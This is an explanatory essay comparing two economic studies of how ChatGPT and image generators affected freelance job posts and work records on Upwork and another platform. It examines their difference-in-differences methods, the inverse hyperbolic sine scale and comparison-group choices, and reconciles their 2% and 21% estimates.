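# Generative AI and online freelance work: Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared with other platform studies

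## How researchers measure AI's effect on freelance platforms

An online freelance platform is a website, such as Upwork or Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short, mostly remote jobs, such as designing a logo, writing a product description or repairing a web page. Much of this work overlaps with what generative AI does, which is to produce text, images or computer code on request. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022, several teams of economists used platform records to study whether clients were hiring less. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork and found 2% fewer jobs for those in writing work. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted clients' offers on a large unnamed platform and found 21% fewer in writing and coding. These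 results look far apart, and interpreting either one requires knowing how the platform works, what it records, and what the economists compared.

### From post to review

Hiring starts with a job post, a client's public offer of a job. On Upwork, the post gives a description, a category, the skills required and the expected output and timeline, and freelancers either send a proposal or answer an invitation from the client. The platform that Demirci and colleagues studied works similarly. Clients there state a budget range, and only freelancers whose profiles list the required skills may bid, each naming a price and a time frame. The average post drew 26 bids, and the maximum budget was typically around $170. Clients read the bids and decide whether to hire someone, but they awarded the job in only about a quarter of the posts in that dataset. When the job is done, the client pays and can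 leave a review. The job is also added to the freelancer's work record, the list of past jobs and pay on their profile, which later clients read before choosing.

Economists expected AI's effects to appear in freelance work before ordinary employment, mainly because the contracts differ. An employee's job is a bundle of tasks. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article by Hui's team, gives the examples of answering email, attending meetings and managing subordinates. A tool that takes over one of these tasks doesn't eliminate the job, and the contract is slow to change anyway. A freelance job is often a single task with one deliverable, so a client who finds that ChatGPT writes a passable product description can stop posting such jobs without dismissing anyone. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), an analysis of company spending, makes a similar case on the grounds that freelance tasks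 are well suited to automation.

The features that make freelance platforms sensitive to AI also make them unusual, and Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to traditional jobs. Later evidence gives this warning some support. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports falls of 20–50% in online demand for skills such as writing and translation, but effects smaller than 1% in Denmark. These figures aren't directly comparable, but a fall in demand on Upwork is still a poor predictor of a fall in office employment.

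### The release dates

All of these studies compare the periods before and after a cutoff date, so their results depend heavily on which date they use. There is little dispute about the date for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Both teams use that day.

The image generators came out in stages during 2022. Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported on 6 April that OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and that only a screened group of testers could use it. Wider access began on 20 July, when OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised invitations to a million people on the waiting list and gave users the right to sell their images. OpenAI removed the waiting list in September, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). (A timeline on that page puts the beta in June, which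 the dated July announcement contradicts.) Midjourney, a rival generator from a small lab of the same name, also opened to the public in July. The Decoder's *Midjourney* places the opening a week after OpenAI's beta, though other accounts give different days in July. Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Its developer let anyone download the model, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* confirms that the licence allowed commercial use.

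OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and for image work Hui and colleagues count everything after that month as "after". Demirci and colleagues start their "after" period on 20 July and list DALL-E 2 under September, when anyone could sign up. OpenAI was admitting only about 1,000 users a week in the spring, so very few clients could have replaced a designer with DALL-E 2 before July. If the tools had no effect until people could use them, the April date includes some unaffected months in the "after" period and biases the estimate towards zero. Hui and colleagues call their choice conservative, which seems fair.

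### Work records and job posts

Work records give the start date and pay of each job, so economists can follow the same person before and after the release of ChatGPT and compare newcomers with veterans. Hui and colleagues collected the records of about 80,000 freelancers. The average person in their sample started a job only once every two to three months, so the detail in such data comes from the number of people in it. Brookings, by contrast, describes freelancers as often completing several projects a month.

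These records have serious gaps, though. Hui and colleagues took them from profiles as they stood in April 2023, so accounts closed by then are missing. If the writers whom ChatGPT hurt most had closed their accounts, the remaining writers would show a smaller loss than writers as a whole had suffered. Demirci and colleagues give this survivorship bias as a reason to count job posts instead. The records also exclude work done off the platform. A freelancer may have few recorded jobs because clients posted fewer or because more freelancers were competing for them, and Hui and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

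Counts of job posts come closer to measuring demand, because they include posts that lead to no hire and do not depend on which freelancers have stayed on the platform. But they do not show who lost work or what anyone earned. Because three quarters of posts end in no hire, a fall in posts also need not mean an equal fall in hiring. Suppose 100 posts lead to 25 hires, and then 21 of the posts disappear. If none of those 21 would have led to a hire, there are still 25 hires. If they came from serious clients, hiring falls by much more than a fifth. Clients can also give more work to freelancers already under contract without writing a new post.

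Researchers add up job posts to get a total for each kind of work, but they average work records across freelancers. If a tenth of the writing jobs disappear and a tenth of the writers leave, the total falls while the average number of jobs per remaining writer stays the same.

### Difference-in-differences

Both teams use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because demand on a platform also changes with the seasons and the wider economy.

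In a hypothetical example, weekly writing posts fall from 100 to 75 after ChatGPT arrives, while posts for a comparison group of work that ChatGPT can do little of fall from 100 to 95. Researchers use the comparison group's decline to estimate how much writing posts would have fallen without ChatGPT, which gives an expected 95 posts. The actual 75 posts are 21% fewer than expected (75/95 ≈ 0.79).

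Economists usually do this calculation in logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The log change is ln(75/100) = −0.288 for writing and ln(95/100) = −0.051 for the comparison group. The difference between them, −0.236, is the log estimate. To convert a log estimate *b* into a percentage change, economists calculate exp(*b*) − 1, which gives −21% here. The conversion hardly matters for small estimates, since −0.02 becomes −2%, but reading −0.236 as a 23.6% fall would be wrong. The main estimate in Demirci and colleagues is −0.234, which converts to the 21% fall they report.

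That percentage is a fall relative to the comparison group, so a result of −21% is compatible with a shrinking platform or a growing one. In the invented case, total posts fell from 200 to 170. If writing posts had instead fallen only to 90 while the comparison group grew to 114, the ratio would still be 0.79 and the log estimate −0.236, but total posts would have risen from 200 to 204. *Winners and losers of generative AI* reports that demand on a leading platform did rise after ChatGPT's launch, even as demand for skills that the chatbot could replace fell well below its expected path.

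With real data the teams run a regression, which in outline is

outcome = *β* × (affected × after) + group effect + period effect + error

The group effect absorbs lasting differences between groups, such as writing being a bigger category than audio work. Hui and colleagues use one such effect for each freelancer. The period effect absorbs changes that affected all work on the platform in a given week or month. *β* is then the extra change in the affected group after the release. Subtracting the average changes that Demirci and colleagues publish, as in the invented case, gives almost the same result as their regression. The log number of writing posts drops by 0.49 after ChatGPT, and the three kinds of comparison work drop by 0.13 on average. The difference is −0.36, and the regression's estimate for writing is −0.362, or −30%.

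Most freelancers in most months start no job, and zero has no logarithm. Hui and colleagues therefore use the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)), which equals zero at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. Near zero, changes on this scale cannot be read accurately as percentages. A freelancer who goes from one job to none has lost 100% of the work, but moves by −0.88 on this scale, which the usual conversion would turn into a fall of 59%. Both teams also try count models, which are regressions built for whole numbers with many zeros.

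Published exposure indexes help researchers decide which work belongs in which group. An exposure index rates each occupation by how closely its abilities or tasks match what AI models can do. In the index that Demirci and colleagues use, writers score 1.17 and data entry keyers 0.17. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress, such scores measure technical feasibility. They do not show whether anyone adopts the tool or uses it to replace a worker.

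No grouping perfectly separates work affected by AI from work that isn't. If ChatGPT also took some work from the comparison group, both groups lose work and the method understates the damage. Hui and colleagues treat their ChatGPT estimates as a lower bound for this reason. The method can also overstate the damage. If a client saves money on writing and spends it on a video, the exposed group loses work and the comparison group gains it, and both changes widen the gap.

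### Parallel trends

The figure of 95 expected writing posts depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe 2023 without ChatGPT, so researchers check the months before the release, estimating the gap between the groups in each month relative to a reference month. If the groups were moving together, the earlier gaps should be near zero and a lasting gap should appear only after the release. Both teams chart these estimates, and both charts roughly fit this pattern.

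Demirci and colleagues also formally test whether all the earlier gaps are zero. The p-values are 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for the image generators, so the data do not reject parallel trends. This is limited support, because the ChatGPT comparison involves only six kinds of work and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference. They also run a placebo test that treats November 2021 as ChatGPT's release date. The estimate, −0.068, is not statistically significant, but taken at face value it is a relative fall of almost 7% before ChatGPT existed. On the log scale, it is more than a quarter of the size of the real estimate.

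The choice of sample also matters. The team left out social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis because the earlier trends in those fields were not parallel. Excluding them is defensible, but it makes the parallel-trends check easier to pass. The main estimate barely changes, to −0.251, with a broader comparison group that includes some of the omitted work, which is reassuring.

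Hui and colleagues use ChatGPT data that begin in January 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT's release, so a regular winter dip in writing work could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. They therefore also compare the affected freelancers with themselves in the same months a year earlier, and still find losses.

Data from the months before a tool's release cannot rule out another shock that arrives at the same time. Demirci and colleagues excluded blockchain and cryptocurrency jobs because a slump in that industry was affecting demand for them, but a less publicized slump among buyers of another kind of work would be harder to spot. The staggered releases of AI tools help with this problem, because an outside event that hit writers in December 2022 would not explain a similar loss among designers that began months earlier. Hui and colleagues give this as a reason for studying the image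 generators as well as ChatGPT.

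## The work records of Upwork freelancers: Hui, Reshef and Zhou

### The sample

Upwork sorts its freelancers into 215 occupations. In April 2023 Hui and colleagues searched each occupation and downloaded the 568,647 profiles that the site returned. They kept about 80,000. Freelancers had to have finished at least one job since January 2022 and to work in a single occupation, because the team could not assign someone who does both writing and video editing to one group. The team also dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5% or more than 500% of their average pay across their first five jobs. Some freelancers set up a fake first job to improve their work record, and a very unusual payment may be a sign of this.

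For the ChatGPT analysis, the team followed 79,322 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023, including five months after the release. The team's later article for Brookings mentions six to eight months, which does not fit these dates. For each freelancer and month, they counted the jobs started and added up what those jobs paid. Most of these freelancers did little work on Upwork. They earned an average of $181 a month, and in 95% of the monthly records, earnings were $570 or less. The image sample is about the same size but must begin earlier, since it has 18.5 monthly records per freelancer and the team's chart for it starts in 2021.

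Besides missing closed accounts, the team saw each freelancer's occupation only as it stood in April 2023, when all the data were collected. A copywriter who relisted as a social media manager in January would count as a social media manager throughout, and any writing jobs they had lost would lower the comparison group's figures instead of the affected group's. The single-occupation rule also removes about 15% of freelancers, who already had a second line of work to turn to when writing jobs became scarce.

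### The groups and the regression

For ChatGPT, the affected group is freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting. Hui and colleagues chose these partly because earlier research had ranked writing among the five occupations most exposed to the chatbot. They also compared Google searches that paired "GPT" with the names of nineteen kinds of work on Upwork, and "GPT writing" was by far the most common. For the image generators, the affected group is freelancers in design, image editing and art, excluding video and audio editors.

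The team compared writers and image workers separately with freelancers in the remaining occupations, which Brookings says include administrative services, video editing and data entry. The comparison group also appears to include programmers. Demirci and colleagues count coding as work that ChatGPT affects, so including programmers may lead the team to understate writers' losses.

Besides the effects for each freelancer and each month, the regression controls for the freelancer's average feedback score, past monthly income and number of jobs completed so far. When judging statistical significance, the team allowed for outcomes moving together among people in the same occupation. The evidence therefore comes more from the 195 occupations than from 80,000 separate people.

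### The results

On the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, writers' monthly jobs fell by 0.020 and their monthly earnings by 0.052, which the team reports as drops of 2% and 5.2%. The image results are almost the same.

| Change relative to the comparison group | Writing work | Image work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month, inverse hyperbolic sine | −0.020 | −0.021 |
| Earnings per month, inverse hyperbolic sine | −0.052 | −0.052 |
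| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 percentage points | −1.4 percentage points |
| Jobs per month, Poisson model | −0.154 (−14%) | −0.053 (−5%, not significant) |
| Jobs per month, negative binomial model | −0.149 (−14%) | −0.028 (−3%) |

Older accounts give larger losses for image workers. Koziatek (2023), in *Study*, a Washington University news report, used the first version of the paper and put the losses at 3.7% of jobs and 9.4% of earnings. The team had revised these figures to 2.1% and 5.2% by the time it wrote a column for VoxEU, an economics site, and the revised figures also appear in the October 2024 manuscript. Hui and colleagues published the article in the journal *Organization Science* the following month.

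Hui, Reshef and Zhou find it reassuring that the two sets of results match. In both cases the losses also grew over the months after the release, as one would expect if clients were gradually adopting the tools.

A writer's chance of starting a job fell by 1.2 percentage points. That is about 7% of the average for the whole sample, in which 18% of freelancers started a job in a typical month. VoxEU understates the drop by describing it as being 1.2% less likely to get work. Hui and colleagues put it at about 10% of baseline employment, which would fit if writers were already less likely than the average freelancer to start a job.

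### Why "2%" is not a 2% fall in jobs

These results do not fit together if the 2% is an ordinary percentage. Between 7% and 10% fewer writers started a job in a given month. In a separate regression on the months with work, those who did start one took about 4.7% fewer jobs. Multiplying the two (0.93 × 0.953 or 0.90 × 0.953) gives a total fall of between 11% and 14%. This is rough, because the people who still had work after ChatGPT may have differed from those who had it before, but it is hard to see how the total could have fallen by only 2%.

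The explanation is the large number of zeros. Consider 1,000 invented freelancers, of whom 180 start two jobs each in a month and the rest start none. Their average is 0.36 jobs, close to the real sample's 0.35. Suppose that 18 of the 180 find no work. The number of jobs falls by 10%, from 360 to 324. The inverse hyperbolic sine of two is 1.44 and that of zero is zero, so the average on this scale falls by 18 × 1.44 / 1,000, or 0.026. Read as a percentage, that would be a loss of only 2.6%, because the average includes the 820 people who had no jobs to lose.

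Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved a more general result. If a treatment changes the share of people whose outcome is zero, the estimate on any scale of this kind depends on the units of measurement, unlike a true percentage, and a researcher could get an effect of any size by choosing the units. One of their examples is a South African trial that gave jobseekers certified test results to show to employers. Average working hours rose by 11%, but the economists who ran the trial measured hours per week and reported a 20% rise, from an estimate of 0.201. When Chen and Roth reran the analysis, they got 0.417 with hours per year and 0.031 with full-time equivalents.

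Chen and Roth also show that multiplying the outcome by a large factor *a* shifts the estimate by about ln(*a*) times the change in the share of people with a nonzero outcome. Hui and colleagues measured earnings in dollars. Using cents instead would multiply the outcome by 100 and shift the estimate by about 4.6 × −0.012, or −0.055. The reported earnings loss would rise from 5.2% to nearly 11%, although nobody's income had changed. Chen and Roth found eleven papers in the *American Economic Review* since 2018 that interpreted such an estimate, and ten of them misread it as a percentage or an elasticity.

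For researchers who want a percentage, Chen and Roth suggest a Poisson model, which estimates the change in the average outcome and handles zeros without transforming the data. Hui and colleagues report Poisson and negative binomial models in an appendix. For writers, the Poisson coefficient is −0.154, a fall of about 14% (exp(−0.154) − 1), and the negative binomial coefficient is −0.149. The team cites these models only as robustness checks, and Chen and Roth do not discuss Upwork. But by their argument, the best reading of the study is that writers started about 14% fewer jobs. That is much closer to the 21% fall in job posts that Demirci and colleagues found for writing and coding.

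The 14% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4% to −24% in the Poisson model. The negative binomial estimate looks more precise, but the team did not allow for shared ups and downs within occupations in that model. The note to the appendix table also mentions freelancer effects but not month effects. If the team left month effects out, a general decline on Upwork could account for part of the 14%. This is less worrying because the rough figure of 11–14% above comes from regressions that do include them. A Poisson model also needs its own version of parallel trends, in which the average number of jobs would have changed by the same percentage in both groups. The team's charts do not test this directly because they check the trends on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale.

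The count models give much smaller losses for image workers, of 5% and 3%. The 5% estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with jobs halving or rising by 75%. Image workers were more active, with 24% starting a job in a typical month, so a given change on the original scale is a smaller proportion of their jobs. The two groups' nearly identical results on that scale therefore don't show that AI took an equal share of each group's work.

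The choice of scale also affects the estimate of Upwork's losses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou illustrate the stakes by applying the 5.2% to the company's 2023 revenue of $689 million, which gives a possible loss of about $34 million a year, assuming AI comes to replace work across the whole platform. This calculation treats 5.2% as a true percentage of earnings. The paper has no count model for earnings, so the size of the loss in dollars remains unknown.

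### How well the estimates hold up

The finding that writers and image workers started fewer jobs holds in most of the team's checks. It remains statistically significant when the team groups freelancers into about 60 broader industries or uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly simulating the data. Adding one to each outcome and taking logarithms gives similar estimates for writers (−0.015 for jobs and −0.043 for earnings), but this transformation has the same problem with zeros, so it can't be used to determine how large the loss was.

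The earnings finding is weaker. Without the control variables for each freelancer's record, the estimate shrinks from −0.052 to −0.035 for writers and from −0.052 to −0.022 for image workers, and neither is statistically significant. Hui and colleagues describe the estimates without controls as largely the same size but noisier, which understates the change for image workers, whose estimate falls by more than half. The fall in jobs remains significant in both groups without the controls, at −0.015 for writers and −0.032 for image workers.

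There is a good case for preferring the version without controls. Past income and completed jobs keep changing after ChatGPT's release, possibly because of ChatGPT. A writer who loses work to ChatGPT in December starts January with less past income and fewer completed jobs than they otherwise would have. Controlling for these differences means adjusting for part of the effect the regression is supposed to measure, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

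In another check, the team matched affected freelancers with similar ones in the comparison group, using past work and income, education, badges, success rates and hourly rates. Losses grew slightly for writers, to −0.022 for jobs and −0.074 for earnings, and barely changed for image workers. The matching was meant to use freelancers' traits from before the release, but badges, success rates and hourly rates were available only as of April 2023, when AI could already have altered them.

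The comparison with the same months a year earlier gives −0.015 for writers' jobs and −0.095 for their earnings. For image workers the figures are −0.043 and −0.170. This comparison includes only affected freelancers, so any general decline on Upwork from one year to the next would appear as an effect of AI. Writers' chance of starting a job hardly changes here, although its fall was one of the clearest results in the main analysis. Their earnings in the months with work drop steeply.

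### Did a strong track record help?

Hui and colleagues expected that experienced and well-regarded freelancers might be safer, as skilled workers often are when demand falls. They tested this with six measures: number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level that past clients had asked for, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate, and success rate on earlier jobs. For each measure, they estimated whether freelancers who scored higher had smaller or larger losses.

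Among writers, the estimates for all six measures point towards larger losses for those with stronger records. For the number of jobs, the estimates are statistically significant for every measure except the number of past jobs. Among image workers, higher past earnings, skill levels and success rates go with larger losses, but the badge, the hourly rate and the number of past jobs make no significant difference.

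Hui, Reshef and Zhou call this suggestive evidence that top freelancers suffered more, and according to Koziatek they cautioned that the result was not definitive. The caution is justified, mainly because of the months in which freelancers start no jobs. Suppose that established freelancers start two jobs in 40% of months and occasional ones start two jobs in 5% of months, and that AI then eliminates a tenth of each group's working months, so that both lose 10% of their jobs. On the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, the established group falls by 0.058 and the occasional group by 0.007. The regression would show a far larger loss for top freelancers even though both groups lost the same share of their jobs. Count models for freelancers with strong and weak track records could distinguish a larger proportional loss among top freelancers from an equal one, but Hui and colleagues do not report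 any.

The badge, hourly rate and success rate date from April 2023, after the events whose effects they are used to explain. A writer who lost clients could have lost the badge as well, which would make badge holders look safer than they were. A writer who raised their rate might have started fewer jobs for that reason alone. The success rate varies so widely around its average of 0.62 that most values must be near zero or one, so it may mainly distinguish freelancers with an established score from those without one.

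The finding also depends on how the team divides freelancers. In the August 2023 working paper, Hui and colleagues compared people above and below the median on each measure. Among writers, the success rate made almost no difference to the number of jobs (−0.002), but in the later version its estimate is the largest of the six. For earnings, only the badge made a significant difference in the working paper. Splitting at the median discards information, so we should expect weaker results, but a robust pattern should not depend so much on this choice.

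Publicity for the article dropped most of these reservations. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, says that top performers were hit hardest. It quotes Hui as saying that every 1% of additional past earnings brought a further 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a 1.7% drop in income. The same sentence appears in the article, but it misreads the regression. Past earnings are also on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, and the estimate of −0.005 for jobs is for a one-unit increase, which means earning about 2.7 times as much. A freelancer with twice the past earnings would therefore see an additional change of about −0.0035 in jobs and −0.012 in earnings, whereas the published sentence, taken literally, implies a further 50% drop in jobs.

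It is safer to conclude that a strong record did not visibly protect anyone, which would still be surprising. Hui and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, top freelancers may do different kinds of jobs that AI happens to be better at. Second, weaker freelancers may have taken up AI more readily and gained more from it, as several experiments with AI tools would suggest. In their Brookings article, the team favours this explanation and argues that clients then had less reason to pay extra for a reputation. Third, clients who switched to a nearly free tool may have replaced top freelancers because doing so saved the most money. Top freelancers charged more per job and did not lower their prices significantly after the release. The price data are crude, since the team divided each month's income by the number of jobs.

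Hui, Reshef and Zhou say they cannot tell which of these reasons matters most, because they did not observe who was using AI. How freelancers responded may also be part of the explanation. *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, a later study of a large platform, found that highly skilled freelancers were less likely to move into other kinds of work after ChatGPT's launch.

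## Counts of job posts: Demirci, Hannane and Zhu

Demirci and colleagues counted job posts because work records omit closed accounts and make it hard to separate demand from supply. A client usually writes a post before any freelancer bids. Supply can still affect the number of posts, though, since a client swamped with poor AI-written bids might stop posting.

### The data and the skill clusters

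The team downloaded posts from July 2021 to July 2023 through the platform's data interface and kept about 1.39 million after exclusions. The exact count is 1,386,642 in their February 2024 manuscript, which contains the detailed tables, and 1,388,711 in a later version, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI is already taking jobs, research shows*. The article appeared online in *Management Science* in January 2025 with the same main results. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, which covers the accepted paper, gives the same figures for writing, bids and budgets as the manuscript.

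Clients tag each post with the skills they need, such as "Video Editing" or "Adobe Premiere Pro", and the data contain 2,712 different tags. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu grouped these skills into kinds of work with the Louvain method, an algorithm for finding groups in a network. Each skill is a point in the network, and the more posts ask for two skills together, the stronger the link between them. The algorithm moves each skill into whichever group most increases the density of links inside groups relative to links between them. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats these steps until no move increases that relative density. This produced 42 skill clusters. Each post belongs to the cluster that covers most of its tags, so a post with two writing tags and one design tag counts as writing.

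The team dropped the rarest clusters and merged three that involved programming, which left 15, and used eight of these in the main analysis. For ChatGPT, the affected group is writing, software (including app and web development) and engineering (mostly electronics and technical programming), and the comparison group is data entry, audio services and video services. For the image generators, the affected group is graphic design and 3D modelling, with the same comparison group.

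Demirci and colleagues call the comparison work "manual-intensive", which overstates how manual it is. The ten most common tags in data entry include web scraping and Visual Basic, which can both involve programming. On their exposure index, video editors score 0.66, closer to software developers (0.88) than to data entry keyers (0.17).

The main regression uses the log of the weekly number of posts in each skill cluster in each of 61 countries. It covers only fixed-price jobs, about 80% of the total. Every cluster and country counts equally, so audio services, with about 13,000 posts in two years, influence the result as much as data entry, with 119,000, and a country with a handful of posts a week counts as much as one with thousands.

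### The fall after ChatGPT

The 21% is an average of three rather different results. Writing fell by 30%, software by 21% and engineering by 10%, and the engineering estimate is not statistically significant. The team also used three other methods. Converted to percentages, the results are:

| Method | All three | Writing | Software | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −21% | −30% | −21% | −10% |
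| Negative binomial | −21% | −32% | −16% | −21% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | −16% | −21% | −17% | −10% |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −16% | −24% | −15% | −8% |

Synthetic difference-in-differences gives more weight to the comparison work and earlier periods that best predict how the affected group would have moved without ChatGPT. The Callaway–Sant'Anna method allows the effect to differ between groups and over time. In its usual form, it also measures each later change from the last period before the release, while the main regression uses the average of all the earlier periods. If the team used that form, the smaller estimate implies that affected work had already fallen relative to the comparison group before ChatGPT's release. The two log estimates differ by 0.06, about the size of the relative fall in the team's placebo test. That fall could be noise or a decline already under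 way, but it makes 16% about as defensible as 21%.

The estimates differ most between methods for engineering, and Demirci and colleagues suggest that zeros are the reason. Before ChatGPT, 48% of the weekly country counts for engineering were zero, and afterwards about 55% were. The log regression has 39,528 observations, which equals 6 clusters × 61 countries × 108 weeks, so it includes the zeros. The team must have adjusted them, probably by adding one to every count. Hui's main estimates have the same problem, though it is milder here for large categories such as software. The negative binomial model needs no such adjustment and doubles the estimated loss for engineering. It also ranks engineering below software, although Demirci and colleagues say that the ranking is the same in every model.

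When the team added up job posts across countries before running the regression, which removes most of the zeros, the overall log estimate was −0.291, a fall of 25%. For hourly jobs, the estimate was −0.150, a fall of 14%, and only weakly significant.

To connect these falls to ChatGPT, the team used Google searches that paired "ChatGPT" with each kind of work. Searches such as "ChatGPT writing" rose sharply after the release, while those for the comparison work (data entry, audio and video) stayed near zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches went with 8% fewer posts. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with so few searches for the comparison work, the test largely repeats the original comparison between the two groups. It adds information only through the differences among writing, software and engineering, which fit the explanation poorly. People searched for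 ChatGPT with engineering more than with software, but in the main regression engineering posts fell only half as much as software posts. Some of the engineering searches may have been about "prompt engineering", the practice of writing instructions for chatbots.

### The choice of comparison group

The estimate is less precise than a sample of over a million posts might suggest. ChatGPT arrived everywhere at once, so the estimate depends on how differently the six kinds of work changed afterwards. The team's standard error accounts for this and implies a 95% confidence interval from about −36% to −2%.

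The intervals for the individual kinds of work are less trustworthy. The writing regression has one affected cluster and three comparison clusters, so it can't show how much writing posts might have changed for reasons specific to writing and unrelated to AI. The standard errors are identical for writing and software (0.0543) and nearly the same for engineering (0.0577) because they measure variation in the comparison work, which is the same in all three regressions.

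Six clusters can provide only weak evidence, because there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, the division that the researchers chose would produce the largest relative fall one time in 20. In fact it ties for the largest, because the average log number of posts fell by 0.24 in both engineering and data entry, so swapping them between the groups leaves the gap unchanged.

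That tie is also a problem for the engineering result. Engineering lost nothing compared with data entry alone. The estimated 10% loss comes from including audio and video posts in the comparison group, since they fell by only 0.07 each. Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers* puts the fall in the comparison group at 13%, but this figure averages a much larger fall in data entry with smaller falls in audio and video.

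It is unclear why data entry declined. Clients may have been using ChatGPT to process spreadsheets or write web-scraping scripts, in which case the true losses are larger than the estimates. But if something else was reducing demand for both cheap office work and writing, then comparing writing with video overstates ChatGPT's effect.

One of the team's checks provides some evidence that AI had hurt the comparison group. When they instead compared the affected work with local jobs, which ChatGPT cannot do because someone must be physically present, the estimated loss rose from 21% to 31%. But local jobs are only about 1% of the posts, and they may have been recovering from the pandemic.

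In Upwork's own data, the types of work used for comparison continued to diverge. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and early 2025. Data entry and transcription then fell from about 1.4% of posts to 1.1% in the year to early 2026. These figures are descriptive, cover a later period and come from two companies with an interest in the subject, but they make it hard to treat data entry and video as interchangeable measures of what would have happened without AI. The report also supports the writing result, since content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall.

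A slump in the technology industry could also explain the fall in software posts. Technology companies were laying off staff in the same months and may have cut their spending on freelance programmers too. The regression cannot separate this from an effect of ChatGPT, because the comparison group of data entry, audio and video work would have been less exposed to such a slump.

### Image work

In the year after July 2022, posts for image work fell by 17% relative to the comparison group, with drops of 18% in graphic design and 16% in 3D modelling. ChatGPT was released partway through that year, so the team also ran the regression on the months before then and found a fall of 13%.

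These results are less secure than the ones for writing. With the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, the estimated fall in the months before ChatGPT is only 6% and not statistically significant. For 3D modelling, the same method gives no significant estimate in either period, and the estimate for the months before ChatGPT is slightly positive. The manuscript still describes all the alternative results as significant and comparable.

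The null result for 3D modelling is the more plausible one. The most common tags in that cluster include AutoCAD, Solidworks and building architecture. In 2022, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could make a picture of a house, but not a technical model that a builder could use. If the main regression finds nearly the same loss in 3D modelling, which these tools could barely do, as in graphic design, its estimates may reflect something besides AI. The common tags in the graphic design cluster include HTML, PHP and WordPress, so ChatGPT may have caused some of that cluster's losses after November 2022.

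The image estimate also seems to depend on giving every country equal weight. Graphic design grew from 22.2% to 24.3% of the platform's posts after July 2022, and 3D modelling from 5.5% to 6.0%. Audio and video grew faster. Averaging the log changes in these shares across the kinds of work gives a fall in image posts of only about 7% relative to the comparison group. The team does not report this rough calculation, but the same method applied to ChatGPT gives a fall of 26%, close to the 25% the team found after adding up the countries. The larger falls in image work appear to have been in countries with few posts.

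*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancing in Kenya, cites a separate platform analysis that found losses in text and coding but none in image work.

### Bids, budgets and skill tags

Demirci and colleagues looked at clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, about 35% of the data, to see how the remaining jobs changed. Posts for affected work drew 8.6% more bids than the same clients' posts for data entry, audio and video, and their maximum budgets were 5.7% higher, or about $13 on an average of $222.

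If the 8.6% rise in bids per post held for all clients, the 21% fall in posts would mean that total bids on affected work fell by about 14% (0.79 × 1.086 ≈ 0.86). Freelancers would have reduced their bidding by less than clients reduced their posting, leaving more competition for each job.

According to the abstract of the published article, the remaining jobs are more complex and offer higher pay. The team measured complexity by the number of skill tags, and the manuscript gives the increase as 0.51% in one place and 2.18% in another. The second figure fits the regression, which finds 0.103 extra tags on an average of 4.74. That is a very small change, about one extra tag in every ten posts, and the number of tags is a crude measure of complexity. The budget is the most a client offers, which may differ from what they pay. Neither result implies that anyone earned more for the same work.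 If clients stopped posting their simplest and cheapest writing jobs, the average budget would rise even if every remaining job offered the same budget as before.

### Reconciling 2% with 21%

The 21% fall in job posts covers writing, software and engineering combined, whereas Hui's 2% covers writers alone, so the comparable figure is the 30% fall in writing posts. The 2% is also not a true percentage, and Hui's count models estimate a job loss of about 14%. The gap to explain is therefore between 14% and 30%.

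Much of the difference probably comes from the comparison group. Hui and colleagues don't list the occupations in that group, but their ChatGPT regression includes 195 of Upwork's 215 occupations, and the only exclusions they mention are in image work. The comparison group therefore almost certainly includes programmers, and software posts fell by 21% in the data Demirci's team studied.

Neither team reports how much this matters, but the published estimates allow a rough calculation. Writing and software were both measured against data entry, audio and video, so subtracting the software estimate from the writing estimate removes that group from the comparison. The result is −0.362 + 0.231 = −0.131, or a 12% fall in writing relative to software, which is close to Hui's 14%.

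The match is partly luck, because Hui's comparison group is not entirely programmers. On Demirci's platform, software accounts for about 56% of posts outside writing and image work. If Hui's group had the same mix, and the rest of it moved like data entry, audio and video, the estimate for writing would be −0.362 + 0.56 × 0.231, or about −0.23, a fall of 21%. The assumption about the rest is reasonable, since Demirci's team found that legal, accounting, marketing and statistical work moved much like their comparison group.

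| Writing posts compared with | Log estimate | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | −0.42 | −34% |
| Data entry, audio and video (the team's choice) | −0.362 | −30% |
| Data entry alone | −0.25 | −22% |
| A group that is 56% software | −0.23 | −21% |
| Software alone | −0.131 | −12% |

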